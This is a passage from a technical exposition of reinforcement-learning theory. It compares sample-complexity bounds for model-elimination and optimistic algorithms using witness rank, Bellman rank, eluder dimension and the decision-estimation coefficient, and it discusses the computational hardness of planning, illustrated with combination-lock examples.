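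For a small set of candidates, the cruder argument is better. If each round only has to discard one model, φ can be 3√d times as large and each batch 9d times smaller. With d = 3, each batch is 27 times smaller, so the bound based on the rank is lower only when there are more than about 10,000 candidates, and much lower when there are a trillion.

### What a polynomial bound guarantees

Random presses reach the end of this five-level lock about once in 32 episodes, so 10¹⁶ is clearly not a realistic estimate of the lock's difficulty. The neural-network version of the method, which has no such guarantee, explored the lock for only 125 episodes.

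Because the bound is polynomial, the number of episodes needn't grow exponentially with the horizon. Doubling the number of levels multiplies the leading term by 32, doubling the number of buttons multiplies it by 16, and doubling the rank or halving ε multiplies it by 4, or a little more once the logarithms are included. For random pressing, doubling the levels squares the number of episodes. With a thousand candidates and a thousand policies, random pressing needs more episodes than the bound beyond about 75 levels, where both numbers are above 10²².

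Part of the excess comes from the proof and part from the algorithm. The agent can stop after a few rounds if the models soon agree, so 369 is only the maximum number of rounds. But the algorithm sets the size of each batch in advance for the worst case. Even on an easy problem, DREEM as specified in the theorem would run 4.6 × 10¹³ episodes in its first round.

For the five-level lock, with three states per level, the best possible rate for environments with few states, SAH³/ε², gives 150,000 episodes. DREEM's leading term is 4,800 times larger. The algorithms that achieve the best rate would fail on the version of the lock with random bits, as they did with the flickering lamps. So DREEM's bound is more general, but it has higher powers of H, A and d. Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that such differences in the power of H can matter in practice.

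The theorem doesn't bound computing time. It holds for every environment, but if the rank is close to the number of policies or models, the bound is no better than trying them all. Some environments have ranks that grow exponentially with the horizon, and realizability alone doesn't exclude them.

### Witness rank and Bellman rank

Sun and colleagues use the same ellipsoid argument for their optimistic algorithm, but they can choose the table more freely. Each row of their tables represents a candidate model M that supplies the policy, and each column represents a model M′ being tested.

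The table's entries can be, for example, the witnessed misfit W(M, M′, h) or the Bellman error E(M, M′, h), which here is the error of M′ in the states that M's policy visits. The rank of the Bellman-error table is called the Bellman rank. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* introduced it to bound the number of rounds of OLIVE.

The ellipsoid argument works with any table that has large entries for the model a round exposes and small entries for the survivors. When the optimistic model's policy earns less than predicted, its Bellman error is large at some step. When a model passes the test, its witnessed misfit is small. Any table A with

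κ · E(M, M′, h) ≤ A(M, M′) ≤ W(M, M′, h)

for some κ between 0 and 1 therefore has both properties. The witness rank is the smallest rank of any such table.

The test functions must be rich enough that W is never smaller than E, so the Bellman-error table itself qualifies with κ = 1. The witness rank is therefore at most the Bellman rank, and every known bound on the Bellman rank also bounds the witness rank. The Bellman rank is at most the number of states in a small environment, and at most the rank of the transition table in a large one. If the agent sees only noisy observations and its value functions depend only on the current observation, the Bellman rank is at most the number of hidden states.

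In factored processes, the witness rank can be exponentially smaller than the Bellman rank. Sun and colleagues use their summed misfit and κ = 1/A for these processes, and the table for the machine with twenty components has a rank of at most 320. No polynomial bound on the Bellman rank can hold for all factored processes, because with such a bound OLIVE would learn them quickly, which would contradict the lower bound for model-free algorithms.

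With witness rank 𝒲 and a class F of test functions, the optimistic algorithm needs at most about

H³ 𝒲² A ln(|M||F|/δ) / (κ²ε²)

episodes. For H = 5, A = 4, 𝒲 = 3, κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 450,000, against 720 million for DREEM. Some of this difference is only a matter of units, because Sun and colleagues assume that a whole episode earns at most 1. If each step can earn up to 1, ε has to be H times smaller on their scale, which raises the figure to 11 million. The remaining factor of 64 is A³. DREEM's threshold shrinks with the square of the number of actions, because it has to rule out errors under every policy. The optimistic agent only has to explain why one policy earned less than predicted, and A enters its bound only through the importance weights. In return for the extra episodes, DREEM's agent gets a model it can use for any reward function.

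The bound for OLIVE has the same form, with the Bellman rank in place of the witness rank and the number of value functions in place of the number of models and test functions. A class of models is at least as large as the class of value functions derived from it, so neither bound is always lower. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model-based algorithm can need far fewer episodes when describing the environment is not much harder than describing its best value function.

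### When the rank is unknown

The agent needs d to set the threshold and the size of each batch, but d depends on the real environment. Henaff handles this with a doubling trick. The agent first guesses that d is 2 and runs DREEM with the threshold, batch size and maximum number of rounds that would be right for that rank. If DREEM returns a policy, the agent accepts it. If the rounds run out, the agent doubles its guess and starts again.

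A guess for d that is too low is safe. The agent chooses the batch size to match the threshold, so its estimates are still within φ of the truth and it still keeps the true model. The guarantee for the returned policy requires only that the true model is kept and that the remaining models agree, and neither condition depends on d. The only risk is that the slab is too thick to cut the ellipsoid, so the rounds run out before the models agree.

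Repeating the run with doubled guesses increases the data needed by only a constant factor. The first guess that is at least d is at most 2d. The data a run needs grows with the square of the guess, so each run needs about a quarter as much as the next, and all the runs together need at most 4/3 as much as the last. The total is therefore less than 16/3 times what a single run with the correct d would need, ignoring logarithms. With d = 3, the agent tries 2 and then 4, and the factor is (4 + 16)/9, or about 2.2. To keep the overall failure probability at most δ, the agent allows run i a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), and these add up to at most δ.

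Guessing the rank can even save episodes. If the true rank is 100 but the models already agree after a few rounds run with a guess of 2, the agent stops there, having used batches one-fiftieth the size it would have used with the correct rank. Sun and colleagues have two unknowns, 𝒲 and κ, so their version repeatedly doubles a guess for 𝒲/κ and, for each guess, tries κ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. This again changes the bound only by constant and logarithmic factors.

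## Telling fast problems from slow ones

A low misfit rank guarantees a fast search, but a designer can't look up the rank in advance. A short list of candidates doesn't guarantee a fast search. Two problems can have the same 1,024 candidates, yet one can take ten episodes and the other a thousand.

### A lock that hides its mistakes

If the ten-step lock gives no sign of a wrong press until the tenth step, each failed episode rules out only one code, and finding the right one can take 1,023 episodes.

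Identifying one code out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information. Each new press on the visible lock gives the agent one bit, whether the press is right or wrong. The agent gets only 0.011 bits on average from its first episode on the hidden lock, because it can predict almost with certainty that the episode will fail.

The misfit table for the last press shows the same difference. The possible runs form a tree, and nine presses lead to one of 512 nodes. Unless those nine presses are all correct, a policy that reaches a node exposes only the two codes that pass through it. The 512 rows are linearly independent, so the table has rank 512, compared with rank 1 for the visible lock.

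Sun and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their proof uses a tree with K actions at each of H − 1 steps and a family of models, one for each of the K^(H−1) paths. In each model, every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except the leaf on that model's own path, where the probability is 0.5 + ε. Any algorithm that runs fewer than about K^(H−1)/ε² episodes has, on some model in the family, at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy more than ε worse than the best.

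The proof treats each leaf as one arm of a slot machine. The agent learns nothing about the other arms by pulling one, and by an earlier theorem, finding the best of N arms takes at least N/(72ε²) pulls. For ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 episodes with ten binary choices and about 1.5 million with twenty, while the logarithm of the number of models only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.9. The true model is in the class and the test functions are rich enough to reveal every error in value, so these two assumptions together are not enough to make a problem fast.

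A small change to the tree makes the problem fast to learn. In the factored process that Sun and colleagues use to show the limits of model-free learners, the final state shows which choices were wrong, so a model-based learner needs only polynomially many episodes.

### What holds for any list of models

An agent that knows nothing about how its candidates are related can still try them more or less one at a time. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag showed in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that this works for any finite list of N environments. In their setting, the next observation may depend on the entire history, and the environment never resets. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the total return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

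Their algorithm is called MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. At each step, the agent computes the best policy for every surviving model. It then finds the policy and the pair of models whose predicted returns differ most over a window of

(1/(1 − γ)) · ln(8/((1 − γ)ε))

steps, which is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. If the gap exceeds ε/4, the agent follows that policy for the whole window. Otherwise it takes one step of the best policy for the first surviving model on its list. In that case the models nearly agree about the return of every policy that might be best, and the policy it follows is within 5ε/8 of the best.

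MERL's rule compares returns, whereas DREEM compares predicted states. A MERL agent would therefore ignore the maze with the coloured lamps, because no candidate model predicts any reward there.

A history never repeats, so the agent can't count how often each outcome follows it, and the test uses returns here as well. The agent compares the return R from the window with the two predictions. The true model's prediction must lie between them, because the true model is still on the list and these two predictions are the furthest apart. The agent records (1 − γ)(V_upper − R) as evidence against the model that predicted more, and (1 − γ)(R − V_lower) as evidence against the one that predicted less. If γ is 0.9, the predictions are 6 and 2, and the true average return is 5.5, the evidence per window averages 0.05 against the upper model and 0.35 against the lower one.

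After E windows, the agent discards a model if the total evidence against it reaches √(2E ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small share of the allowed failure probability. With 1,024 models and an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, the agent should discard the lower model after about 400 windows. Evidence against the true model averages zero, so the total is unlikely ever to reach the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ, MERL is within ε of the best at all but about

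N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

steps. N appears because a window may supply evidence against only one model. The agent doesn't know which member of the pair is at fault, and Lattimore and colleagues name this as the main complication in the proof. Diuk, Li and Leffler had obtained a bound of order N log N in 2009 for the simpler task of finding the best of N predictors, and used it to learn which variables influence which in factored processes. The constants in MERL's bound are very loose. For 1,024 models, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the proof allows nine trillion exploratory windows.

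No algorithm can do better on every list of models, except in the logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues show this with N actions and N models, where model k makes action k slightly better than the rest. Any algorithm then needs on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) steps, for the same reason as in the tree.

On many other lists, MERL is much slower than it needs to be. The visible lock gives no reward whether an attempt fails on the first press or the tenth, so a test that uses only returns shows only that one code was wrong. MERL would therefore be about as slow on the visible lock as on the hidden one. The same problem arises for environments with few states. A list that covers all of them has a length exponential in the number of states, but the data an agent needs grows at most quadratically in that number, because one observed transition is evidence about a large share of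 the models on the list.

For an infinite class, N becomes the number of groups needed to cover it, where two environments can share a group if every policy has nearly the same value in both after every history. Some classes, such as the class of all computable environments, need infinitely many groups, and for these there is in general no finite bound.

This theory counts mistakes by comparing the agent with the best that is still achievable from its current history. An agent that enters a trap where it can never earn reward again makes no further mistakes, since nothing better is available. MERL does not seek out such traps, and Lattimore and colleagues blame the criterion for making MERL look bad in environments that contain them.

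### How long surprises can last

A search is long only if some surviving candidate keeps being wrong about the next trial. Russo and Van Roy introduced the *eluder dimension* in 2013 to measure how long this can go on. In the version in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022), it is the length of the longest sequence of trials x₁, x₂, … in which every trial x_t has some candidate f that was nearly right about the earlier trials,

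Σ_{i<t} (f(x_i) − f\*(x_i))² ≤ ε²,

but is wrong about the next one, |f(x_t) − f\*(x_t)| > ε. Here f\* is the truth. Each elimination round adds a trial to a sequence like this, so the dimension bounds the number of rounds.

For the locks, a trial is a policy, and each candidate predicts the whole run. If the visible lock goes dead on press k, the surviving codes share their first k digits with the true code. A later policy can surprise the agent only if it gets past press k, so the dimension is 10. On the hidden lock, each of the 1,023 wrong codes can cause one surprise, so the dimension is 1,023. If the candidates predicted only returns, the visible lock's dimension would also be 1,023.

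When predictions are a weighted sum of d known features, the eluder dimension is at most about d·ln(B/ε), where B bounds the size of the quantities involved. With ten features and B/ε = 100, this bound is about 46, up to a constant, even though there are infinitely many candidate models. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) treats the number of candidates and the eluder dimension as separate quantities, since a small set of candidates can have a large dimension and an infinite set can have a small one.

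A small eluder dimension is sufficient for fast learning but not necessary. Suppose that pressing the button twice in the hidden lock shows the code on a screen. One exploratory episode now identifies the code, but the dimension is still 1,023 because it is the length of the longest sequence, which never uses the screen. Russo and Van Roy's original definition is even more pessimistic because it compares candidates with each other instead of with the truth. By that definition, even the visible lock has a dimension of 512. Two codes that begin with 1 give the same predictions for every policy that begins with 0, so the sequence can test each part of the tree separately, including parts that the true code has already ruled out.

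Measuring the dimension only near the truth can remove some of this pessimism. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, study classes such as logistic regression, in which a curve turns a weighted sum of features into an expected cost between 0 and 1. They prove that the ordinary dimension of these classes can grow exponentially with S, the maximum size of the weights. Their explicit bound for the logistic curve has exponent min(S, d − 1)/4300, so it becomes large only when S and d are in the tens of thousands. It still rules out a good general guarantee from the ordinary dimension.

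Counting only candidates whose predictions are already close to the truth reduces the dimension to roughly d times a logarithm. The algorithm is optimistic, like the likelihood method, but it can also use other measures of fit. With this localized dimension, the main term of the total shortfall over n rounds grows with √(nη) instead of √n, where η is the average cost of the best action. If η is 0.01, this factor is 10 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds. The exponential dependence on S remains, but only in a term that hardly grows with n.

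### A condition for the likelihood method

Liu and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their optimistic likelihood algorithm is fast. Suppose that in every round, the squared errors of the agent's chosen model on the policies from earlier rounds add up to at most Δ. Their condition requires that the chosen models' errors on the new policies then add up to at most about √(dΔK) over K rounds, where d measures the complexity of the class.

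The simplest case is an agent with d separate buttons that tests one per round. If it has pressed a button n times and the chosen model's squared errors on those presses add up to at most Δ, the model's error on that button is at most √(Δ/n). Over K rounds spread evenly across the buttons, the errors add up to at most

d·√Δ·(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√(K/d)) ≈ 2√(dΔK).

With d = Δ = 10, the total is 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds, it is 0.02 per round.

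The likelihood test keeps Δ proportional to its threshold β. Because the algorithm is optimistic, its total shortfall is then at most about H√(dβK), and the average shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√K.

The condition holds for every problem with a low witness rank, and for these problems Liu and colleagues' bound is smaller than Sun and colleagues' by a factor of the rank. The condition is sufficient for this algorithm to succeed, but other algorithms may be fast without it, as on the hidden lock with a screen.

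Later work has reduced the dependence on the horizon H. In *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, Wang (2025) proves bounds for standard model-based methods that don't grow polynomially with H. They scale with the variance of the policies' returns, which is small when the environment is nearly deterministic. In a lock where every press has a fixed effect, a fixed sequence of presses always earns the same return, so the variance is zero. DREEM's bound, in contrast, contains H⁵ whether or not the environment is noisy.

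### When the agent can't see the state

The hidden lock has only two underlying states at each step, live and dead, but the agent can't see them. This makes it a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the state from its history. Liu and colleagues give a lower bound showing that some such environments require on the order of 2^H episodes for an algorithm to have a one-in-six chance of finding a policy within 1/4 of the best, even with a constant number of actions and observations.

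Learning becomes tractable if the observations say something about the state. Liu and colleagues call an environment α-observable if, for any two distributions ν₁ and ν₂ over the hidden states,

‖observations under ν₁ − observations under ν₂‖ ≥ α·‖ν₁ − ν₂‖,

where both distances are sums of absolute differences. Suppose the hidden lock has a lamp that is green 60 percent of the time when the lock is live and 40 percent when it is dead. The two lamp distributions are 0.4 apart and the two states are 2 apart, so α is 0.2. A lamp that always gave the right answer would make α equal to 1, and without a lamp α is 0.

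If one observation is not enough, the agent can use a sequence of m observations and choose the actions in between. It follows its optimistic policy up to some step, takes one random action, and then performs a test sequence of m − 1 actions. With four actions and m = 4, there are 64 test sequences to run for each step.

The proof describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of a few future tests instead of by hidden states, which is called a *predictive state representation*. When the agent uses its estimates of those probabilities to predict whole futures, any errors in them are magnified. In the hard examples, the magnification factor is at least on the order of 2^H. In an α-observable environment with S hidden states, it is at most on the order of S/α, which is 10 for the lock with the lamp. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the fourth power of this factor, so making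 the lamp half as informative makes the bound sixteen times as large.

The bound does not depend directly on the number of possible observations, so thirty flickering lamps would not worsen it as long as the model class stayed simple. The theorem also covers environments in which the last few observations and actions always determine the hidden state.

The same method works when the hidden state is a quantum system. In *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory*, Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that chooses a measurement at each step and sees only its result, while the measurement changes the quantum memory. Their counterpart of observability is the assumption that a linear map can reconstruct the state after a measurement from the distribution of results without magnifying errors too much. Under this assumption, the optimistic likelihood algorithm's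 total shortfall over K episodes grows as √K, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors. In one application, the agent extracts energy from a sequence of correlated quantum states, and its shortfall equals the energy it wastes because it doesn't know the source.

### Cheap and expensive information

A bound on the number of surprises counts every surprise equally. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study a problem in which the reward lost to a surprise depends on where it happens. The agent knows the transitions and rewards but not which actions are valid, and after an invalid action it earns nothing more in that episode. Whether an action is valid depends on the sign of a weighted sum of d features, and each attempt reveals the sum exactly.

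The agent keeps every set of weights that fits its observations and follows the best policy under the most favourable set. Each episode that reveals anything new fixes the weights in one more independent direction, so at most d episodes can fall short, and the total shortfall is at most dH. For some environments, every algorithm has a total shortfall of at least H(d − 1)/4. With d = 51 and H = 100, the upper and lower bounds are 5,100 and 1,250.

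Optimism does badly in a second example, although these bounds suggest that it is nearly as good as anything else. The agent faces 51 doors, and one of them leads to a total reward of 100. A fifth of the others open onto a corridor that gives a reward of 1 per step, and at its end the agent can check, at a loss of at most 2, whether a given door is the right one. The remaining doors give no reward. The optimistic agent believes that any untried door may be worth 100 and the corridor at most 99, so it never goes back to the corridor. It loses about 2,000 on average. An agent that uses the corridor as soon as it finds it loses less than 500. Reboul and colleagues give an algorithm that plans its exploration this way.

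Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define a measure of difficulty that weighs what a policy costs against what it reveals. The *decision-estimation coefficient* compares the candidates with a guess M̄ about the environment:

dec_λ(M, M̄) = min_p max_{M ∈ M} E_{π∼p}[ V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) − λ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

The agent chooses p, a distribution over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true model M to make the outcome as bad as possible. The difference V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) is the reward the agent loses by running π instead of the best policy for M. D² measures how well the data would distinguish M from the guess M̄. It is the squared Hellinger distance Σ(√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the distributions over runs that M and M̄ predict, and it lies between 0 and 2. The number λ is the amount of reward the agent is willing to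 lose for each unit of D².

If the coefficient is small, the agent either earns nearly as much as possible or learns that its guess is wrong. Foster and colleagues use this idea in their Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm, which keeps one running estimate of the environment instead of eliminating models. It uses that estimate as M̄ and draws its next policy from the minimizing distribution. Its total shortfall over T episodes is at most about T·dec_λ + λ·ln|M|.

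For a slot machine with A arms, the coefficient is proportional to A/λ. With ten arms, 10,000 pulls and 1,000 candidate models, the best λ is about 120, which gives an upper bound of about 1,660, ignoring constants. The corresponding lower bound is √(AT), or about 316, and has no ln|M| term.

The coefficient clearly separates the locks. Suppose the guess is the average of all 1,024 codes, so that every sequence of presses opens the lock with probability 1/1,024. On the hidden lock, the agent can do no better than enter a random code, which loses 0.999 on average and gains only 0.0029 units of information, so the coefficient is positive until λ reaches 348. On the visible lock, a random code gains 0.906 units, because the run usually ends at a point that was not certain under the guess, and the coefficient is zero from λ = 1.1. With the screen, the agent gives up the full reward of 1 but gains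 1.94 units.

| | Visible lock | Hidden lock | Hidden lock with a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory episodes needed in the worst case | 10 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Eluder dimension, relative to the true code | 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Price λ at which loss and information balance | 1.1 | 348 | 0.5 |

The choice of guess M̄ affects how hard a problem looks. If M̄ is a single code instead of the average, the hidden lock looks easy, because the agent can enter that code and either open the lock or refute the guess. The original upper bound allowed averages as guesses, while the lower bound allowed only models from the class, and the difference between the two bounds can be arbitrarily large. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removed this gap by proving lower bounds that also allow averages. It replaces the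 penalty on distance with a limit, so the opponent may choose only models whose expected squared distance from the guess is at most ε². When the agent only has to return a good policy at the end, it can explore with one distribution over policies and choose its final answer from another.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in T, no algorithm can guarantee a loss after T episodes below this coefficient's value at ε² = 1/T, and the paper's algorithm achieves the coefficient's value at ε² = ln|M|/T. On the hidden lock, trying a random code gives the agent 0.0029 units of information per episode, so it can't tell the codes from their average until T is about 350. The upper bound requires about 2,400 episodes, and the actual worst case is 1,023.

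The coefficient is therefore both necessary and sufficient, up to the total error in estimating the model, which is at most ln|M| for a finite class. Foster, Golowich and Han do not close this gap, and it can be substantial. For a slot machine whose average rewards are linear in d features, the coefficient gives a lower bound of about √(dT), but the best possible total shortfall is about d√T, which is ten times larger when d is 100. In other cases the lower bound is tight. It is √(HSAT) for environments with few states, up to factors of the horizon, and exponential in d for environments in which only the best value function is linear in d features.

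According to *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025), a large coefficient implies that many models require very different behavior from the agent but are hard to distinguish using the data it can collect. The paper extends the lower bounds to a chosen failure probability, so that they describe bad runs as well as average ones. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) emphasizes that the same coefficient also determines how much the agent should explore. The rank and the eluder dimension only bound how long a given rule for choosing policies can take, and they can be large for a problem that a different rule would solve in one episode.

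## Planning over the surviving models, and what it costs

The bounds so far cover only the number of real episodes, not the computation. The agent also has to keep track of which models have survived and search them for the next policy to run. With a large model class, both tasks can be infeasible on any computer even when the number of episodes is modest.

### A list too long to write

A small neural network with 1,000 eight-bit weights has 256^1000 possible weight settings, a number with 2,409 digits, and each setting is a candidate model. The number of measurements needed grows with the natural logarithm of that count, which is only about 5,545. With φ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one round of tests on this class needs about 277,000 measurements, compared with 880 for a million models. An agent could collect that much data, but it could never check every candidate one by one.

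The agent can avoid storing a list of surviving models by keeping the data from every round and counting a model as surviving if it passes every test. The likelihood test suits this approach because a candidate passes if its score is within β of the best score in the class, and the agent has to find that best score only once. The Scheffé construction needs a test function for every pair of candidates, and that list is longer than the list of candidates. In some classes, the surviving set also has a short description. In a lock with a thousand steps, for example, the surviving codes are all the codes that begin with the digits found so far.

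With an implicit list, the agent can check any one candidate quickly, but it also has to find particular surviving models, such as the two whose predictions differ most or the one that predicts the most reward.

### What the agent searches for

DREEM searches over pairs of surviving models and over all policies at once. On the ten-step lock, it combines 523,776 pairs of codes with 1,024 sequences of presses, which takes half a second on a computer that checks a billion combinations per second. On a twenty-step lock, the same search takes 18 years, even though the exploration it plans needs at most twenty episodes. These locks have an obvious shortcut, trying the next unknown digit, but a general class of models does not.

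Planning to tell even two models apart is harder than planning for a reward. Backward induction finds the best policy for a reward because rewards add up over the steps, so the value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Disagreement between models doesn't add up this way, because once the early steps of an episode have shown which model is right, the later steps can reveal nothing more about that pair. The planner therefore has to track both the current state and how probable each model makes the history so far, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the horizon.

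Optimism needs only one model and one policy at a time. With a short list, the agent can compute the best policy for each model separately, which takes a million quick backward passes for the twenty-step lock. With an implicit list, it has to choose the model and the policy together, using only models that pass every earlier test, which is called constrained planning. Sun and colleagues write that their algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation because of this step. The tests are linear in the transition probabilities, but the value of a state is not, because computing it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown later values.

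Suppose a press succeeds with probability p, and success leads to a state worth q, so the press is worth v = pq. The combinations p = 0, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 0 both give v = 0. Their average, p = q = 0.5 with v = 0, is invalid because v should be 0.25. Convex optimization relies on the average of two valid solutions being valid, so its guarantees don't apply here.

This happens even in environments with few states. Planning with optimistic models is easy there if the agent tests models separately in each state, because it can then work backwards and pick the most favourable next-state probabilities in each one. But the misfit test limits an average over states, so a model may be more wrong in one state if it is less wrong in another, and the agent can't choose these probabilities one state at a time.

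### When the search falls short

A practical planner might try many policies and keep the one that produces the most disagreement among the surviving models. Suppose this disagreement can fall short of the maximum by up to η. If the planner finds nothing above DREEM's stopping threshold of ε/A, the largest disagreement could still be as high as ε/A + η, or ε + Aη when the policy chooses its own last action.

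The cruder version of the stopping proof lets each of its two value gaps grow by up to Aη, and the tighter version limits their combined growth to Aη. If the agent also computes its final policy imperfectly, losing ζ under the chosen model, the total loss is at most

ε + Aη + ζ.

With four actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound on the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The agent could bring it back to 0.1 by aiming for ε = 0.05 and using a planner whose error is at most 0.0125, but halving ε requires four times as much data.

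These mistakes matter only when the agent stops. Any disagreement above the threshold that the planner finds exposes a wrong model, so the bound on the number of rounds still holds.

In practice, nobody knows η. Suppose the agent has found nine digits of the ten-step lock, so two codes remain. Only one in 512 sequences of presses reaches the tenth digit. A planner that tries 100 random sequences in simulation misses it 82 percent of the time. It then reports zero disagreement, although the true value is 2, the largest possible. The agent stops, picks one of the two codes, and is wrong half the time. Random search in the model rarely reaches the tenth digit, just as random pressing rarely does on the real lock, although simulated attempts don't use the real lock. A planner that works backwards from the state where the two codes differ finds the right sequence in one pass.

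The agent can catch some of these failures by running its final policy. In this example it would earn 0 where the chosen model predicted 1. The check doesn't help if the chosen model underestimates a better policy, because the agent never runs that policy.

An optimistic agent is less sensitive to planning error. If its planner finds a surviving model whose predicted value is within ζ of the highest, the final loss grows from 5ε/8 to at most 5ε/8 + ζ, with no factor of A. The agent still needs an accurate value for the policy it runs. Otherwise, the gap between predicted and actual reward may come from the planner's calculation error rather than the model, and a round of testing may eliminate no models.

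### Counting calls to a simpler subroutine

For large model classes, counting arithmetic operations is not very informative, because nobody can guarantee how long it takes to train a neural network. Theorists instead assume a subroutine, called an oracle, that solves some standard problem, and count how often an algorithm calls it. The weakest oracle in common use does supervised learning: given a set of examples, it picks a function from a fixed class whose average error on them is nearly the lowest in the class.

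Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* to compare three tasks in low-rank environments. In these environments, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one depending on s and a and the other on s′. The table shows the best known value of this measure for each task, with a worked example for ten steps, four actions, d = 10 and error ε = 0.1.

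| Task | Supervised-learning calls | Error allowed in each call | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation: find the value of a given policy in a given model | 1 | ε²/H | 1 call, error 0.001 |
| Planning: find the best policy in a given model | H | ε²(AC − 1)²/(AC)^(2H) | 10 calls, error about 10⁻¹³ |
| Constrained planning: find the best value over all models that fit the data | 2^(d²) · H, with logarithms omitted from the exponent | As for planning | About 10³¹ calls, error about 10⁻¹³ |

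C measures how well the training examples cover the states the agent can reach. It is at least 1, and the example sets it to 1.

Evaluating a policy is easy because the agent can simulate it in the model, add up the rewards and fit a function to the totals. Planning needs only ten fits, one per step, but they must be extremely accurate. The agent fits the values for the last step, then works backwards, using each fit to compute the targets for the step before. Each target takes the maximum over the next actions, so it can select the action whose value the earlier fit got most wrong. The bound on the error therefore grows by a factor of AC at every step. With four actions and C = 1, the bound after ten steps is about 350,000 times the error of a single fit. If the squared error of a fit falls in proportion to one over the number of examples, reducing it to 10⁻¹³ takes about ten trillion simulated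 transitions. Simulating them takes computing time but no real episodes.

The method for constrained planning covers the possible models with a fine grid and plans for each grid point, so it also relies on enumeration. Optimistic elimination is a form of constrained planning. The hierarchy does not include DREEM's search, which is over two constrained models and a policy. All the bounds on computation are upper bounds, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether less computation would suffice.

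### The weakest subroutine that is enough

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) study how strong a subroutine exploration requires. They consider environments in which each observation determines which of a few hidden states the agent is in, but the agent doesn't know the mapping from observations to states. For example, a robot's camera image might always determine which of 100 positions it is in. The agent starts with a class of possible decoders from images to positions and must find a small set of policies that reach every hidden state about as often as possible.

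In *one-context regression*, the agent predicts a label from one observation, and the average label depends only on the hidden state. In *two-context regression*, it predicts a label from a pair of observations. Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is sufficient for exploration with ordinary episodes and, under a mild condition on the decoders, necessary.

To show that it is sufficient, they build up the policies step by step:

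1. The agent collects pairs of consecutive images and mixes them with false pairs, whose second image comes from another episode.
2. It fits a function that predicts whether a pair is real. This function indicates how likely one image is to follow another.
3. It groups images that the function treats alike, since they probably show the same position.
4. It gives itself an artificial reward for reaching each group and looks for a policy that earns it.

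Two-context regression is necessary because any exploration algorithm can be turned into a method for it. Given examples (x₁, x₂, y), the reduction simulates a two-step environment. The agent sees x₁ and chooses an action a between 0 and 1 as its guess for y. It then moves to x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise to a dead state. For example, if y is 1, a guess of 0.7 reaches x₂ 91 percent of the time. The policy that reaches a given hidden state most often therefore best predicts y for pairs whose x₂ belongs to that state. One-context regression then identifies which policy to use for each x₂.

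If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, one-context regression is enough. The agent can go back to the same observation many times, so it only has to predict which saved observation each new one came from. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that one-context regression is not enough for ordinary episodes, so returning to old observations can make the computation easier.

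For low-rank environments, which are more general, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the counterpart of one-context regression is not enough even with such returns. This is consistent with the hierarchy above because Huang and colleagues let the agent fit a model of the probabilities of whole next states, which is harder than learning to predict one label, and they assume a good supply of starting points for simulation.

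### Hardness results and what they assume

Planning can be hard even when the agent knows the environment exactly. The factored model of the machine with 40 components has only 12,800 parameters, but backward induction has to compute 44 trillion values for it, one for each step, state and action. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that planning in factored processes is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The optimal value function may also not factor, so the agent may have no compact way to represent it.

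In each round, OLIVE, the algorithm that eliminates value functions, searches for the value function and policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose average Bellman error is near zero on every earlier batch of data. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) prove in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* that this search is NP-hard even when the environment has few states and the agent measures all averages perfectly.

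Averaging errors over a batch can make planning computationally hard. Suppose earlier batches have fixed the values, and a new batch covers thirty states with two actions each. The policy's choice in each state contributes one of two known errors, and the thirty errors must add up to zero. Choosing one number from each of many pairs to reach an exact total is a well-known NP-hard problem.

In environments with few states, supervised learning and linear programming take only polynomial time, so OLIVE can't run on a polynomial number of calls to them unless P = NP. R-max and its successors learn such environments with little computation, so the hardness comes from OLIVE rather than the learning problem. Sun and colleagues say this hardness result does not cover their model-based algorithm, which may therefore have an efficient implementation.

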